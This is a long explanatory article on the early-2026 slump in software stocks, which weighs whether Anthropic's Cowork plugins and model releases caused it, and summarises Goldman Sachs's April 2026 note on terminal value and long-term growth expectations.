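# AI disruption fears and the 2026 slump in software stocks flagged by Goldman Sachs

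## What do investors pay for when they buy a software company?

In early 2026 investors sold shares in software companies because they feared that artificial intelligence (AI) would erode those companies' profits over time. The fall was one of the industry's largest in years, and the US investment bank Goldman Sachs (2026) attributed it to doubts about long-term prospects rather than to current results. In late April, when the main index of large US software and IT service companies was down about 17% for the year, the bank pointed out that most of a stock's value comes from profits more than ten years away. AI puts those distant profits in doubt. Investors had been willing to pay for them, and especially confident in doing so for software, in large part because of how software companies charge their customers.

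### Renting software by the seat

Before about 2000, a business usually bought a program once and installed it on its own machines. Under software as a service, or SaaS, the vendor runs the program on owned or rented servers, and customers reach it through a web browser and pay a subscription for as long as they use it. Salesforce, which started in 1999 and sells software for tracking customers and sales, was among the first to show that the model could make money. By 2023 it was the main way of delivering applications. Vendors price much business software by the seat, meaning one user's licence. A customer that pays 100 dollars a month for each of its 200 salespeople brings in 240,000 dollars a year, and more if it hires more salespeople.

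When the contract runs out, the customer renews, cancels or negotiates. Nearly all of Salesforce's revenue comes from such contracts. Subscriptions and support brought in 10.8 billion of the 11.3 billion dollars in revenue that Salesforce (2026) reported for the quarter to July 2026. The company also had 66.3 billion dollars of remaining performance obligation, which Salesforce's *FY26 Annual Report* (2026) defines as future revenue that is under contract but not yet recognised. This is about a year and a half of revenue at that quarter's pace.

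Software customers also cost little to serve. Gross margin is the share of sales left after the direct cost of delivering the product, which for a SaaS vendor is mostly hosting and customer support. Since all customers typically share one version of the program, adding another costs little. NYU Stern's *Margins by Sector (US)* (2026), a table compiled by finance professor Aswath Damodaran, puts the gross margin of US software companies at 71.7% in January 2026, against 34.4% for all non-financial companies. The software companies spent 16 cents of each dollar of sales on research and development and another 24 on selling and administration, but still kept about 33 cents as operating profit, compared with 13 for non-financial companies as a whole.

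These totals make the typical software company look more profitable than it is. NYU Stern's *PE Ratio by Sector (US)* (2026), another of Damodaran's tables, shows that 70% of the same 309 companies were losing money, so a minority earns the sector's profits.

Growth needs little physical capital either, at least for vendors that rent their computing. Verdict (2026) reported that Salesforce's operations produced 15 billion dollars of cash in its last fiscal year and that free cash flow, the amount left after spending on things like equipment and buildings, was 14.4 billion. That leaves about 0.6 billion for physical investment, at a company with 41.5 billion in revenue. (Microsoft and Oracle, which build enormous data centres, are a different case.)

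### Why the revenue looked safe

Replacing business software takes more work than cancelling a subscription. A company that has kept its customer records in one program for ten years must move the data, rebuild the links to its other programs and retrain its staff before it can leave. Most customers therefore renew, and small differences in renewal rates compound over time. If 95% of subscription revenue renews each year, a vendor that sells nothing new still has about 60% of today's revenue after ten years, compared with about 20% if 85% renews.

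The pandemic looked like a test of this loyalty. Orlando Bravo, whose private equity firm Thoma Bravo buys software companies, recalled in the Milken Institute's *Conversations with Mike Milken* (2020) that hedge fund blogs had predicted ruin for software and that his firm was nervous. But corporate customers kept paying for their software while they stopped paying rent, and Bravo called the revenue "more stable than real estate." He had an interest in saying so, since his firm raised a $17.8 billion fund that year. Even customers who pay their bills in a bad year may not want the product fifteen years later.

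In 2021 Thoma Bravo bought Medallia, which makes software for measuring what customers and employees think, for 6.4 billion dollars. A group of lenders led by the investment firm Blackstone lent nearly 2 billion dollars for the deal. Lenders normally look at how much cash a borrower can generate. This group used a looser measure tied to Medallia's recurring revenue, according to Insurance Journal's *Software Buyout King Orlando Bravo Attempts an AI-Era Reboot* (2026), so it was in effect lending against the company's subscriptions.

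### Pricing money that has not arrived yet

An investor who buys a share gives up money now in the hope of getting more later. The discount rate is the yearly return the investor requires for the wait and the risk. The present value of a future payment is what that payment is worth today at that rate. At a discount rate of 10%, 100 dollars due in one year has a present value of 91 dollars, because 91 dollars earning 10% grows to about 100 in a year. The same 100 dollars due in fifteen years is worth only 24 dollars today. At a rate of 8%, the present value of the one-year payment rises only slightly, to 93 dollars, while that of the fifteen-year payment rises by almost a third, to 32 dollars.

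Distant years matter more when a company's payments grow. Suppose the first payment, a year from now, is 100 dollars and payments grow 8% a year. The fifteenth payment is then 294 dollars. At a 10% discount rate, its present value is 70 dollars, compared with 91 dollars for the first payment. Because growth offsets most of the discounting, each year adds nearly as much value as the year before it, and the many years after the first ten can together add more value than the first ten do.

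Analysts can't forecast every future year separately. They forecast profits up to some horizon, ten years in Goldman's model, and estimate a single present value for all later profits, called the terminal value. For a company whose profits investors expect to grow for decades, the terminal value makes up most of the total. Salesforce's customers have committed to about a year and a half of revenue, and most of what a shareholder pays for is profit after that point, from renewals that nobody has signed.

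For quick comparisons, investors use multiples such as enterprise value divided by yearly sales. Enterprise value is the value of a company's shares plus its debt, minus its cash. That is roughly the cost of buying the whole business, since the buyer takes over the debts and gets the cash. In January 2026, US software companies had an enterprise value of 11.4 times their yearly sales, compared with 3.5 times for non-financial companies in general, according to NYU Stern's *Revenue Multiples by Sector (US)* (2026).

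Most of this large gap in enterprise value relative to sales reflects software companies' higher margins. They earn two and a half times as much operating profit per dollar of sales as other companies. Enterprise value is about 34 times operating profit for software companies and 26 times for the rest, a premium of about 30%.

The forward P/E gives a similar picture. It is the share price divided by the earnings per share that analysts expect over the next twelve months, and in Damodaran's January figures it averaged 34.1 for software and 27.7 for the whole US market. The ratio depends on which earnings are used. In April 2025, an MSCI index of US software and services companies stood at 29.3 times expected earnings and 39.1 times the past year's earnings (MSCI, 2025).

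Investors paid a premium for software companies because they expected faster growth. NYU Stern puts expected earnings growth over the next five years at about 23% a year for software companies, compared with 14% for the market. Such high share prices also depend on what happens after those five years, which few investors worried about for a long time. In an April article on technology shares, Goldman Sachs (2026) quoted its chief global equity strategist, Peter Oppenheimer, who attributed the high valuations to "unwavering confidence" that these companies could sustain their growth and to historically low discount rates.

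### Chatbots and agents

Much of the worry in 2026 concerned AI agents, which are AI systems that use files, programs and other tools to carry out tasks with many steps. A chatbot can explain how to chase unpaid invoices or draft a reminder, but it leaves the user to act on its reply. An agent with the right permissions can open the accounting program, find the overdue invoices, write to each customer, record what it sent and check a week later who has paid.

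The difference matters for software companies because a person doing that job by hand needs a seat in the accounting program and probably another in the email program. An agent needs access to the same data, but it is far from clear that anyone will buy a seat for each agent. Software companies also sell agents, such as Salesforce's Agentforce.

### Three measures of software stocks

Accounts of the 2026 slump rely on several measures of software stocks, and the figures seldom agree.

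The 17% figure is for the S&P 500 software and services index. YCharts' *S&P 500 Software & Services (Industry Group) (^SPXSWSVG)* (2026) lists it as an industry-group index, meaning it covers the companies in the S&P 500, the standard index of large US companies, that fall into one group of an official classification. MSCI's *Global Industry Classification Standard (GICS®) Methodology* (2026) includes IT consulting and internet infrastructure in this group, along with application software (the programs people work in) and systems software (such as operating systems and databases). Accenture, a consulting firm, is therefore in the same group as Salesforce. Amazon is excluded despite its huge cloud business because most of its revenue still comes from retail, according to Wang's *An Overview of GICS and S&P U.S. Sector & Select Industry Indices* (2026).

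The S&P index weights companies by market value, so Microsoft is by far the largest company in it. In MSCI's indices of the same industry group, Microsoft made up 47.6% of the US version in April 2025 and 49.0% of the world version in October 2026, according to MSCI (2026). Its share of the S&P index is probably similar.

IGV is an exchange-traded fund, meaning its own shares trade on a stock exchange, and news reports often use it to represent the software sector. It follows an index of US and Canadian software companies that leaves out consultants. Under S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P North American Sector Indices Methodology* (2024), the index also includes a few game and media stocks, then Electronic Arts, Take-Two and Snap, and no company can exceed 8.5% of the index when the weights are reset each quarter. Price changes between resets can push a company above that limit. Stock Analysis'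 *iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF (IGV)* (2026) lists Microsoft at 9.2% of the fund on 4 March 2026, followed by Palantir at 8.9%, Oracle at 7.4% and Salesforce at 7.2%. On 1 December, iShares (2026), which runs the fund, reported 49.0% in application software and 44.5% in systems software.

The cap alone can greatly change an index's return. If Microsoft fell by 10% and every other software company by 30%, an index with half its weight in Microsoft would lose 20%, and one with 9% in Microsoft would lose 28%. Wang gives a real example from the wider technology sector, where S&P publishes capped and uncapped indices with the same members. Over the three years to December 2025, the uncapped index gained 38.8% a year and the capped one 33.3%.

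Valuations also differ between measures. *Software rethought* (2026), from the Dutch asset manager Robeco, puts the index behind IGV at 22 times forward earnings in February 2026, well below the 34 in Damodaran's January table. Software shares fell between the two dates, but the figures also cover different companies, since Damodaran's 309 include many too small for IGV.

The third measure is Goldman's own basket of software stocks. The bank puts together themed groups of shares that its institutional clients can trade as a unit (Goldman Sachs, *Flagship Baskets*). These baskets are designed for betting on or against a theme, and they don't have to represent an industry as an index does. Goyder (2026), in *Options traders pile into tech hedges after software rout*, gave the software basket's losses without naming its members, which makes them hard to compare with the other two measures. According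 to the same report, the basket closed on 4 February 2026 down 19% since New Year and roughly 30% from its 2025 high, so the size of the loss depends on the starting date.

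## What happened to software stocks in early 2026, and did Anthropic's tools cause it?

The S&P 500 software and services index peaked in October 2025. By 4 February 2026 it was 26% below that peak and had lost nearly 13% in the last six trading days, according to Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026). Those figures imply that the index was already about 15% below its peak on 27 January, before the six-day fall began.

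By then investors had a new reason to worry. On 12 January Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, launched Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that can read, edit and organise files in a folder the user gives it access to. By 18 January the tool's popularity was already pushing down software shares, according to Semafor's *Claude’s new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026). The losses sped up at the end of the month.

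### Eleven plugins

On Friday 30 January, Anthropic released a set of plugins for its Cowork agent. A plugin is a bundle of files that adapts the agent to one kind of job. According to Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins*, it can contain skills (written instructions for a type of task), connectors (links to other programs and data), commands that the user can type, and sub-agents that take on part of the work. Anthropic published 11 of the plugins as open source and said its own staff had built and used them.

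The legal plugin reviewed documents, flagged risks and tracked compliance. The finance plugin built models and tracked key metrics, and the sales plugin researched prospects and prepared deals. Others covered marketing, customer support, data analysis, product management, biology research, company-wide search and personal organisation. The last helped users write their own plugins.

The release looked modest. Anthropic had presented the plugins as a fairly minor update, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (2026), and hadn't launched a new model with them. The plugins were a research preview for paying users and were stored on each user's own machine. Better tools for sharing them across an organisation were still weeks away. Some of the plugins also relied on the software that investors feared for. For instance, the sales plugin connects to a company's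 customer database, according to Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026), and Salesforce sells customer databases.

### The rout of 3 February

The market seems to have moved little on the Monday. On Tuesday 3 February, the S&P index fell nearly 4% and a JPMorgan software index fell 7%, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*. Several of the worst losses were at companies that sell legal and financial information rather than software. The table combines figures from that article and from Reuters.

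| Company | Main business | Fall on 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | Nearly 20% |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal database Westlaw, news | Nearly 16% |
| RELX | Legal and other data, including LexisNexis | 14% |
| London Stock Exchange Group | Stock exchange, financial data | Nearly 13% |
| MSCI | Stock market indices | About 7% |
| Apollo, Ares, Blackstone, Blue Owl, Carlyle, KKR | Asset management, private lending | 3% to 11% |

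FactSet, which sells financial data, also lost more than a tenth of its value that day, and Salesforce and Workday fell by less (Zahn, 2026, *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*). The advertising groups Omnicom and Publicis dropped 11% and 9% early that week, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*, and shares in the credit-data company Experian and the accounting-software company Sage fell too. IT service companies also fell, and the newsletter Memorandum listed a one-day move in an index of IT stocks among the plugins' effects.

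The asset managers, unlike the publishers, had lent heavily to software companies. Blackstone, for example, led the loan for Medallia. Analysts at the investment bank Oppenheimer wrote that investors feared weakness in software would lead to bad loans.

Accounts of the day often give a loss of 285 billion dollars, but they disagree about what it covers. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* ties it to the S&P software index, while Memorandum says that it spans software, financial services and asset management. The broader version fits the other numbers better. Reuters put the index's loss from 28 January to 4 February at about 830 billion dollars, or nearly 13%, which makes the whole index worth roughly 6.4 trillion at the start. A 4% fall on the Tuesday would then come to only about 230 billion. (Headlines that spoke of a trillion dollars were rounding up the 830 billion.)

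Jeffrey Favuzza, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, called the event the "SaaSpocalypse". The word caught on at once. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) cites a Bloomberg headline of 4 February that already uses it.

On that Wednesday the S&P software index fell another 0.73%. Thomson Reuters regained nearly 2%, but bargain hunters mostly stayed away. Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the asset manager Schroders, told Reuters that fast progress in AI had made long-term valuations harder to defend. He added that tools that let businesses manage with fewer staff threatened per-user pricing.

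### More shocks in February

Shares fell again after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February. The model could run teams of agents in parallel, and Anthropic promoted it for financial research. FactSet fell another 10%, and S&P Global, Moody's and Nasdaq, which all sell financial data or ratings, also dropped sharply. Nolan thought the model's research abilities were the likely reason, though OpenAI had released a new coding model on the same day.

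On 20 February Anthropic introduced Claude Code Security, which looks for vulnerabilities in software and suggests fixes for a person to review. Shares in security software companies fell. OpenAI and Google already had similar tools, Aardvark and CodeMender, so investors can't have learned much about what AI could do from the announcement, though they did learn that Anthropic intended to compete in another market.

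In late February, the firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by James van Geelen and Alap Shah, who described it as a scenario rather than a prediction. In it, AI agents take over services that people pay for to avoid tedious work, such as travel booking, tax preparation and routine legal work. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 falls 38% from its peak. Software companies lose money and default on their loans, which hurts private lenders. Readers viewed the report millions of times, and news outlets linked it to falls in the shares of large technology and financial companies. Critics attacked its economics. The report contained no new sales figures and announced no new product, so any fall it caused came from investors finding the story of AI disruption more believable.

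IBM's shares also fell in the same few days. Anthropic had promoted its coding agent as a way to modernise programs written in COBOL, a decades-old language that many banks and insurers still depend on. IBM's business includes maintaining such programs. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, cites a Reuters report that IBM's shares then had their steepest one-day fall since 2000.

By 23 February the S&P software index had fallen 25% since Cowork's launch on 12 January. The next day Anthropic announced plugins that work directly with products from Salesforce, Intuit, Docusign, FactSet and others, and software shares jumped but recovered only part of their losses.

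### Two figures for April

The slump lasted into spring. IGV was down about 30% by 10 April, around the low point. The S&P index was down about 17% for the year by 28 April, the figure in Goldman Sachs's note.

Much of the gap comes from Microsoft's far greater weight in the S&P index. If Microsoft's shares had not moved and every other software company's had fallen 33%, the S&P index, with about half its weight in Microsoft, would be down about 17%, and IGV, with about 9%, would be down about 30%. The weights could therefore explain the entire difference only if Microsoft's shares had barely fallen, which is unlikely because they fell 2% to 3% in the first week of February alone.

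The dates probably account for the rest, since a fall measured at the low point is larger than one measured 18 days later. The S&P index had been lower earlier in the year. If it stood near its New Year level on 12 January, a 25% fall by 23 February and a 17% fall by 28 April mean it gained about 11% between those February and April dates.

### Were the plugins to blame?

The best evidence that Anthropic's tools caused the slump is which stocks fell and when. Legal publishers fell by more than most software companies after a legal plugin came out, and financial data companies fell after the release of a model aimed at financial research. The same thing happened with security software and with IBM. When Anthropic announced partnerships instead, software shares rose. A general retreat from expensive technology stocks would not produce that pattern, or single out a London-based legal publisher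 or a French advertising group. These industries rarely move together, and their common link in February was that they sell the kind of work the plugins were built to do.

Some matches between Anthropic's announcements and price moves would occur by chance, because the company announced something almost every week and financial journalists look for news to explain recent price moves. But it is unlikely to be a coincidence that legal publishers lost 14% to 16% within two trading days of a legal tool's release, with no other apparent legal news.

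The timing of the slump as a whole fits the theory much less well. On the Monday evening before the rout, the S&P index was already about 22% below its October peak, and by Wednesday evening it was 26% below. The six-day run of losses began on Wednesday 28 January, two days before Anthropic released the plugins. Reuters put the index's loss for the following week, up to Wednesday, at nearly 5%, so it must have lost around 8% between 28 January and the close on Friday 30 January. Roughly two thirds of the 830 billion dollars had therefore been lost before the day the slump is named after. Thomson Reuters, too, had been falling for about a week before its 16% drop.

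Software companies were also reporting quarterly results in late January, and some of those results disappointed investors. A bad reception for Microsoft's results alone could have a large effect, since a 10% fall in its shares would take almost 5% off the S&P software index.

Software shares were also expensive at the start of the year. Expensive shares have further to fall when investors lose confidence, but a high price doesn't explain why they fall on a particular day.

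Investors were also moving money out of technology stocks in general. On 4 February the S&P 500 lost 0.51%, while the Nasdaq Composite, which has more technology stocks, lost 1.51%. Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI runs on, fell 3.4%, and Alphabet, which develops AI models, fell 2%. If investors had been worried only that AI would take business from software companies, they would have had little reason to sell Nvidia or Alphabet.

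AI may still have caused the slump, since investors were worrying about agents before the plugins came out. In October Jim Reid, a strategist at Deutsche Bank, warned clients that picking AI's long-term winners and losers was "close to pure guesswork" and that prices would swing as a result. James St. Aubin of Ocean Park Asset Management said in February that the selloff had arguably begun the previous quarter, as investors realized how disruptive AI could be. On that view, Anthropic's releases focused a fear that was already spreading on a particular day and particular companies. The plugins can explain most of the fall on 3 February but little of the 22% that the index had lost by the evening before, although Cowork itself may have contributed to the January part of that loss.

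### Measuring the effect of an announcement

Researchers who want something firmer than a matching date use event studies. They first estimate how a share normally moves with a benchmark, usually the whole market, over several months before the event. Then they look at the days around the event and subtract the return that the benchmark predicts. What remains is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × benchmark return)

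Here β is how strongly the share normally responds to the benchmark, and α is the share's usual drift. If a share with a β of 1.2 and no drift falls 5% on the day of an announcement, and the benchmark falls 1%, the benchmark accounts for 1.2 points of the share's fall and the abnormal return is −3.8%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

The method measures how much an event surprises investors. If they fully expect a product, its launch won't move stock prices, even if the product later does great damage. A large abnormal return shows that investors changed their minds, but it doesn't show whether they were right to.

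After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, shares in companies highly exposed to generative AI outperformed shares in companies with little exposure by about 5%, according to Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023). They used AI to rate how much generative AI could affect the tasks in each occupation, then rated companies by the occupations of their staff. The effect was stronger for companies that owned valuable data. Investors apparently saw a chance to get more from each employee. The researchers treated exposure through a company's staff as separate from exposure through its products, and investors in 2026 were worried about the latter.

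#### Prometeia: a change of sign

FinTech Global's *Generative AI shifts from market boom to disruption risk* describes how the research firm Prometeia tracked changes in the stock market's response to AI news. Prometeia studied the returns of S&P 500 companies around AI events, adding 13 events from May 2025 to February 2026 to an earlier set that began in 2022. It adjusted the returns for the overall market, company size and share price relative to the company's assets, then added up the remaining "abnormal" returns from five days before each event to ten days after.

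Software and IT companies' returns averaged 0.75% below expectations in the ten days after AI news, compared with 0.37% above for events in the earlier period. Returns for financial companies, including banks and insurers, went from 0.32% above expectations to 0.33% below. FinTech Global calls the result for financial companies statistically significant but doesn't say whether the software result is.

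The change of direction is consistent with growing fear, but the windows are so long that it is hard to attribute the change to the events themselves. The 13 windows of 16 trading days each add up to 208 days, about the number of trading days between the start of May 2025 and the end of February 2026. The windows must therefore either overlap or cover nearly every day of the period. In both cases, software stocks that were falling for unrelated reasons would appear to react badly to AI news.

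#### Gong: IT services and COBOL

Gong used much shorter windows on 31 companies. Eight, including IBM, Accenture and Cognizant, sell IT services or systems and earn money from maintaining old software. Another 16 are banks, insurers and payment companies that may run on such software. The other seven, including Microsoft, Salesforce and Adobe, were the comparison group. The table gives average cumulative abnormal returns from one trading day before each event to one day after.

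| Event in 2026 | IT service vendors | Banks, insurers and payment companies |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January: Anthropic webinar on using its coding agent in IT services | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| 24 February: news of AI modernising COBOL reaches the wider market | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| 5 March: Anthropic study of AI and the labour market | 0.0% | −3.1% |

The most striking number is the vendors' 6.4% loss in February, which is consistent with the idea that investors punished companies whose income was under threat more than companies that might save money on repairs to old systems. Gong also scored each company by how often its official filings mentioned terms such as COBOL and mainframe, but the score did not reliably predict which shares fell. Being a vendor was associated with an extra loss of 2.6 points, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Gong calls the exercise exploratory.

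Nearly all of the February effect also comes from a single day, 23 February. When Gong started the window a day later, the vendors' loss shrank from 6.4% to 0.9%, and the financial companies showed a small gain. The S&P software index hit its low on 23 February, when the Citrini scenario was also in the news and reportedly hurting financial shares. The study cannot separate the scenario's effect from that of Anthropic's tools.

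A more basic limit is that Gong's study can't show whether Anthropic brought down the software sector. Gong measured every company against software stocks, so the average abnormal return of the software group is zero by construction. Even if software shares had halved, the table would not show it. The study can still help to explain why IBM did worse than Microsoft.

#### The problem of the slow Tuesday

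Gong's events do not include the plugin release of 30 January. A three-day window centred on that Friday would have missed the rout, which began a few hours after the window ended on Monday evening.

Such delays have happened before. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outside analyses and figures on the model's use had spread, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). When another Chinese model, Kimi K3, came out in 2026, the market responded almost immediately. The Chinese AI company Zhipu lost 35.1% over the following days, while Alibaba and Tencent, which also build models but have other large businesses, had no significant losses. Other important news came out during both periods. Measuring price moves over a longer period to catch slow reactions,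 as Prometeia did, also captures more of this unrelated news.

#### Borri and colleagues: new models and AI use

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) covers far more companies and events than the other studies. It uses data on actual AI use at OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 models and handles roughly 2% of the world's AI traffic. The study combines weekly growth in the amount of text processed, money spent and number of users into one measure. It then uses the previous 13 weeks of data to estimate how strongly each US company's shares rose or fell when AI use grew unusually fast.

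They applied this to 29 releases by leading AI developers between 2024 and early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6. From each release to five trading days later, the fifth of companies whose shares moved most closely with AI use beat the bottom fifth by an average of 1.7%. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant. The gap also began to open before the releases, so investors may have anticipated some of them.

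The result shows that new models shift money between companies, but not that software companies lose. AppLovin, which makes advertising software for mobile apps, had the highest exposure in the S&P 500, and technology companies as a whole had exposure close to zero.

Borri and colleagues also looked at software directly, using about 140 listed SaaS companies. If growing use of AI were bad news for these companies, their shares should have done worse in weeks when AI use grew quickly. Over the whole two years there was no clear relation. In the last quarter of the data, during the slump, SaaS returns were almost one percentage point higher in unusually strong weeks for AI use. That doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the displacement story, but it rests on only about 13 weeks. SaaS shares could also easily rise when people use more AI and still fall when Anthropic enters the legal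 market.

The study also suggests how much event windows can miss. Over the whole period, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by about 0.60% a week. When Borri and colleagues left out every week with a major release, the difference was still 0.34%, more than half as large. The 15% fall in software stocks between October and late January may also have come from investors gradually changing their minds, which a study of launch days would miss.

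## What did Goldman Sachs say in April 2026?

In late April, portfolio strategist Ryan Hammond's team at Goldman Sachs published a research note about distant profits. In September 2025, the team had estimated that the S&P 500's valuation multiple would fall by 15% to 20% if long-term growth estimates returned to their early 2023 level, according to Fortune (2025). The worry then was that big technology companies would slow their spending on AI. When Hammond appeared on the bank's podcast in February 2026, the discussion was about industries that AI might disrupt, in Goldman Sachs' *The New AI Trades* (2026). AI could therefore hurt share prices by disappointing investors or by disrupting existing industries, and in both cases much of the damage would come through expectations of long-term growth.

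The note is dated Monday 27 April. Reuters first reported it on Tuesday 28 April and said it had come out on "Thursday", which would have been 23 April. A later version of the story, Siddarth S's *AI disruption puts focus on long-term value of US equities*, changed the day to Monday. The most detailed summary, GMT Eight's *AI Disruption Reshapes US Equity Valuations* (2026), also gives 27 April.

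### The ten-year model

Goldman's main figures come from a dividend discount model, which values a company by the cash its owners will receive. With a ten-year horizon, the standard form is:

value today = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + … + D₁₀/(1 + r)¹⁰ + P/(1 + r)¹⁰

D₁ to D₁₀ are the payments to shareholders in each of the next ten years, and r is the discount rate. P is what the company will be worth at the end of year ten, based on everything it can pay out afterwards. The last term, P converted into today's money, is the terminal value. P depends heavily on the growth rate analysts assume for later years.

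Goldman put terminal value at about 75% of the S&P 500's equity value, the value of the companies' shares. GMT Eight also gives a figure of 72%, but that is a share of enterprise value, which is slightly larger because it adds debt minus cash. The two figures are compatible, because the same terminal value would produce both if debt minus cash were about 4% of the index's enterprise value.

The team also split the index by growth and worked out what would happen if investors assumed one percentage point less long-term growth, for example 4% a year instead of 5%. The table combines figures from GMT Eight and Reuters.

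| S&P 500 stocks | Terminal value as a share of enterprise value | Change in value if long-term growth is one point lower |
|---|---|---|
| High-growth | 84% | −29% |
| Whole index | 72% | −15% |
| Low-growth | 59% | −10% |

High-growth stocks depend only somewhat more on terminal value than the index does, but they lose almost twice as much, mainly because a point of growth affects value more when growth is already close to the discount rate. On this scale, if investors cut their growth assumption by only about 0.6 of a point, a typical high-growth stock would lose 17%, the same as the software index's loss for the year. The comparison is loose because the 29% applies to high-growth companies in general, and the software index also includes consulting firms.

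The 75% share was close to a 25-year high, and Goldman compared it with the dotcom boom, when investors also grew more hopeful about long-term growth. The comparison is a little less alarming because a large terminal value is normal for any business that investors expect to last. Even low-growth companies get 59% of their value from profits after year ten.

The 75% share covers the whole S&P 500, which is why it could be so high during a slump in software stocks. Investors were still paying heavily for the distant profits of large US companies in general, but they had become less sure about those of software companies and, according to GMT Eight, of other businesses with few physical assets.

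### Two findings about P/E ratios

Hammond's team also looked at why some companies have a higher forward P/E than others, and found that implied long-term growth mattered most. A company one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread) above the average for implied growth had a forward P/E about 0.6 standard deviations higher. That is roughly four points, such as 24 times expected earnings instead of 20. Recent earnings growth, balance sheet strength, company size and earnings stability each had about a third as much influence, so one standard deviation in any of them would add a little over one point.

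This apparently strong evidence that investors pay for the distant future may be partly circular. Analysts normally calculate "implied" growth by working backwards from the share price to the growth rate that would justify it. If two companies have the same ten-year forecasts and discount rate, the one with the more expensive shares will have higher implied growth by definition, as well as a higher P/E. To the extent that Goldman calculated growth this way, the four points partly restate the share price and only partly explain it.

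The second finding, however, is that near-term expectations have explained about three times as much of the quarterly variation in multiples since 1990 as long-term expectations have. GMT Eight says this is because long-term forecasts change slowly, and adds that risk premia, the extra returns investors demand for bearing risk, also matter more over short periods.

Both findings can be true because long-term growth can explain most of the difference in P/E between companies while next year's growth explains most of the change in a company's P/E over a quarter. In an invented example, each percentage point of expected long-term growth adds four points to a company's P/E, and each point of expected growth next year adds half a point. Two companies whose long-term growth differs by two points then have P/Es eight points apart. Over the next quarter, investors revise their forecasts for each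 company by a tenth of a point for long-term growth and three points for next year's growth. The first revision moves the P/E by 0.4 points and the second by 1.5.

The second finding, that multiples mostly move with the near-term outlook, fits poorly with the usual account of the software slump. A large fall in multiples within a few months would normally suggest that the near-term outlook had worsened, but according to GMT Eight, near-term earnings expectations had held up. Either software in early 2026 was an exception to the historical pattern Goldman found, or something else changed.

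An exception is quite possible, because the years since 1990 include the recessions of 2008 and 2020, when profits fell suddenly across the economy, and such periods would give near-term expectations a large weight in the average. Also, if Goldman's long-term figures rely on forecasts that analysts seldom revise, they won't reflect changes in investors' views until the analysts catch up.

A higher risk premium could also explain the fall in share prices. An investor who still expects a software company to grow at 5% a year, but is much less certain of it, may want a higher return and so pay less for the shares. In the model, this raises r instead of lowering growth. Either change shrinks the terminal value, so a fall in the share price alone doesn't show which one occurred. GMT Eight takes falling software shares and steady earnings forecasts together as evidence that the market was repricing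 long-term growth. That is probably partly right, but the same combination could also occur if investors had only become more nervous about the future.

### The outlook and the advice to managements

Goldman expected the debate about disruption and the accompanying uncertainty about many companies' terminal values to last at least several quarters. It said the threat would probably be a "persistent overhang until later stages of AI adoption", meaning a worry that keeps share prices lower than they would otherwise be. Reports of the note don't give a date for those later stages.

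The 29% and 15% losses are what would follow if investors cut their growth assumptions by one percentage point, and the reports give no estimate of how likely such a cut is. The bank was fairly optimistic about US stocks as a whole. In an outlook from the same month, Goldman Sachs (2026) forecast that the S&P 500 would rise 6% to 7,600 by the end of the year. Ben Snider, the bank's chief US equity strategist, expected earnings per share to grow by 12% in 2026 and 10% in 2027. The index traded at about 21 times expected earnings, higher than in 87% of the past 40 years, but Snider thought it was close to fair value because profits were near a record.

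In a report first released on 21 September, Snider still expected investors to remain unsure about AI's long-term effect on profits, according to Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs sees S&P 500 at 8,700*. The index's earnings per share had grown 26% over four quarters, but its forward P/E had dropped from 23 to 19 in a year, meaning that investors were paying less for each dollar of expected profit. Doubt about profits in later years would have that effect, though the doubt need not be about disruption. Almost half of the year's earnings growth came from AI investment, and some investors feared that those earnings were a bubble.

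In the April note, Goldman also advised companies to tell investors how large their markets could become, how fast they could grow and how profitable they could be. Only 5% of S&P 500 companies, about 25, had discussed any financial measure more than five years ahead in their latest earnings calls, and most of those were utilities and real estate companies.

Utilities lead here because regulators and long contracts settle much of their income in advance. Salesforce's contracts run out far sooner, so its managers can only guess about 2040, and their pay partly depends on the share price. Investors who doubt that a product will survive AI agents have little reason to be persuaded by the company that sells it. A long-term plan might still help if it included targets that investors could check along the way, such as how much revenue will come from sources other than per-seat subscriptions.

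Goldman also suggested accelerated share repurchases as a sign of confidence. In such a deal, a company pays an investment bank up front to buy back its shares and receives most of them straight away, while the bank buys them in the market over the following months. Academic studies show that share prices usually respond better to these announcements than to ordinary buybacks, GMT Eight reports. A promise about 2040 costs nothing, whereas a buyback costs the company real money. However, Goldman warned that investors may take a very large one to mean that the company has run out of things to invest in. For a software company accused of having no future, that would be the wrong message, so Goldman advised managements to accompany the purchase with a clear statement about growth. (Investment banks, including Goldman, earn money from arranging these deals.)

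### Other views inside the bank

Goldman Sachs analysts published several views on software in spring 2026. In a March report, they advised investors to be selective and warned against "binary bets on software's survival or collapse", according to Asianet Newsable.

Gabriela Borges, who covers US software companies for the bank, pointed out that AI is itself software. Borges expected it to enlarge the software market and make competition fiercer, because code was becoming cheaper to write. New companies built around AI might take most of the growth and leave the older ones with a shrinking traditional business. Borges thought the older companies knew their customers' industries well and were quick to copy new ideas, but still had to prove they could compete.

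If Borges is right, total spending on software could rise for decades while the terminal value of today's vendors falls. A forecast of market growth would not mean that shares in the older companies will hold their value.

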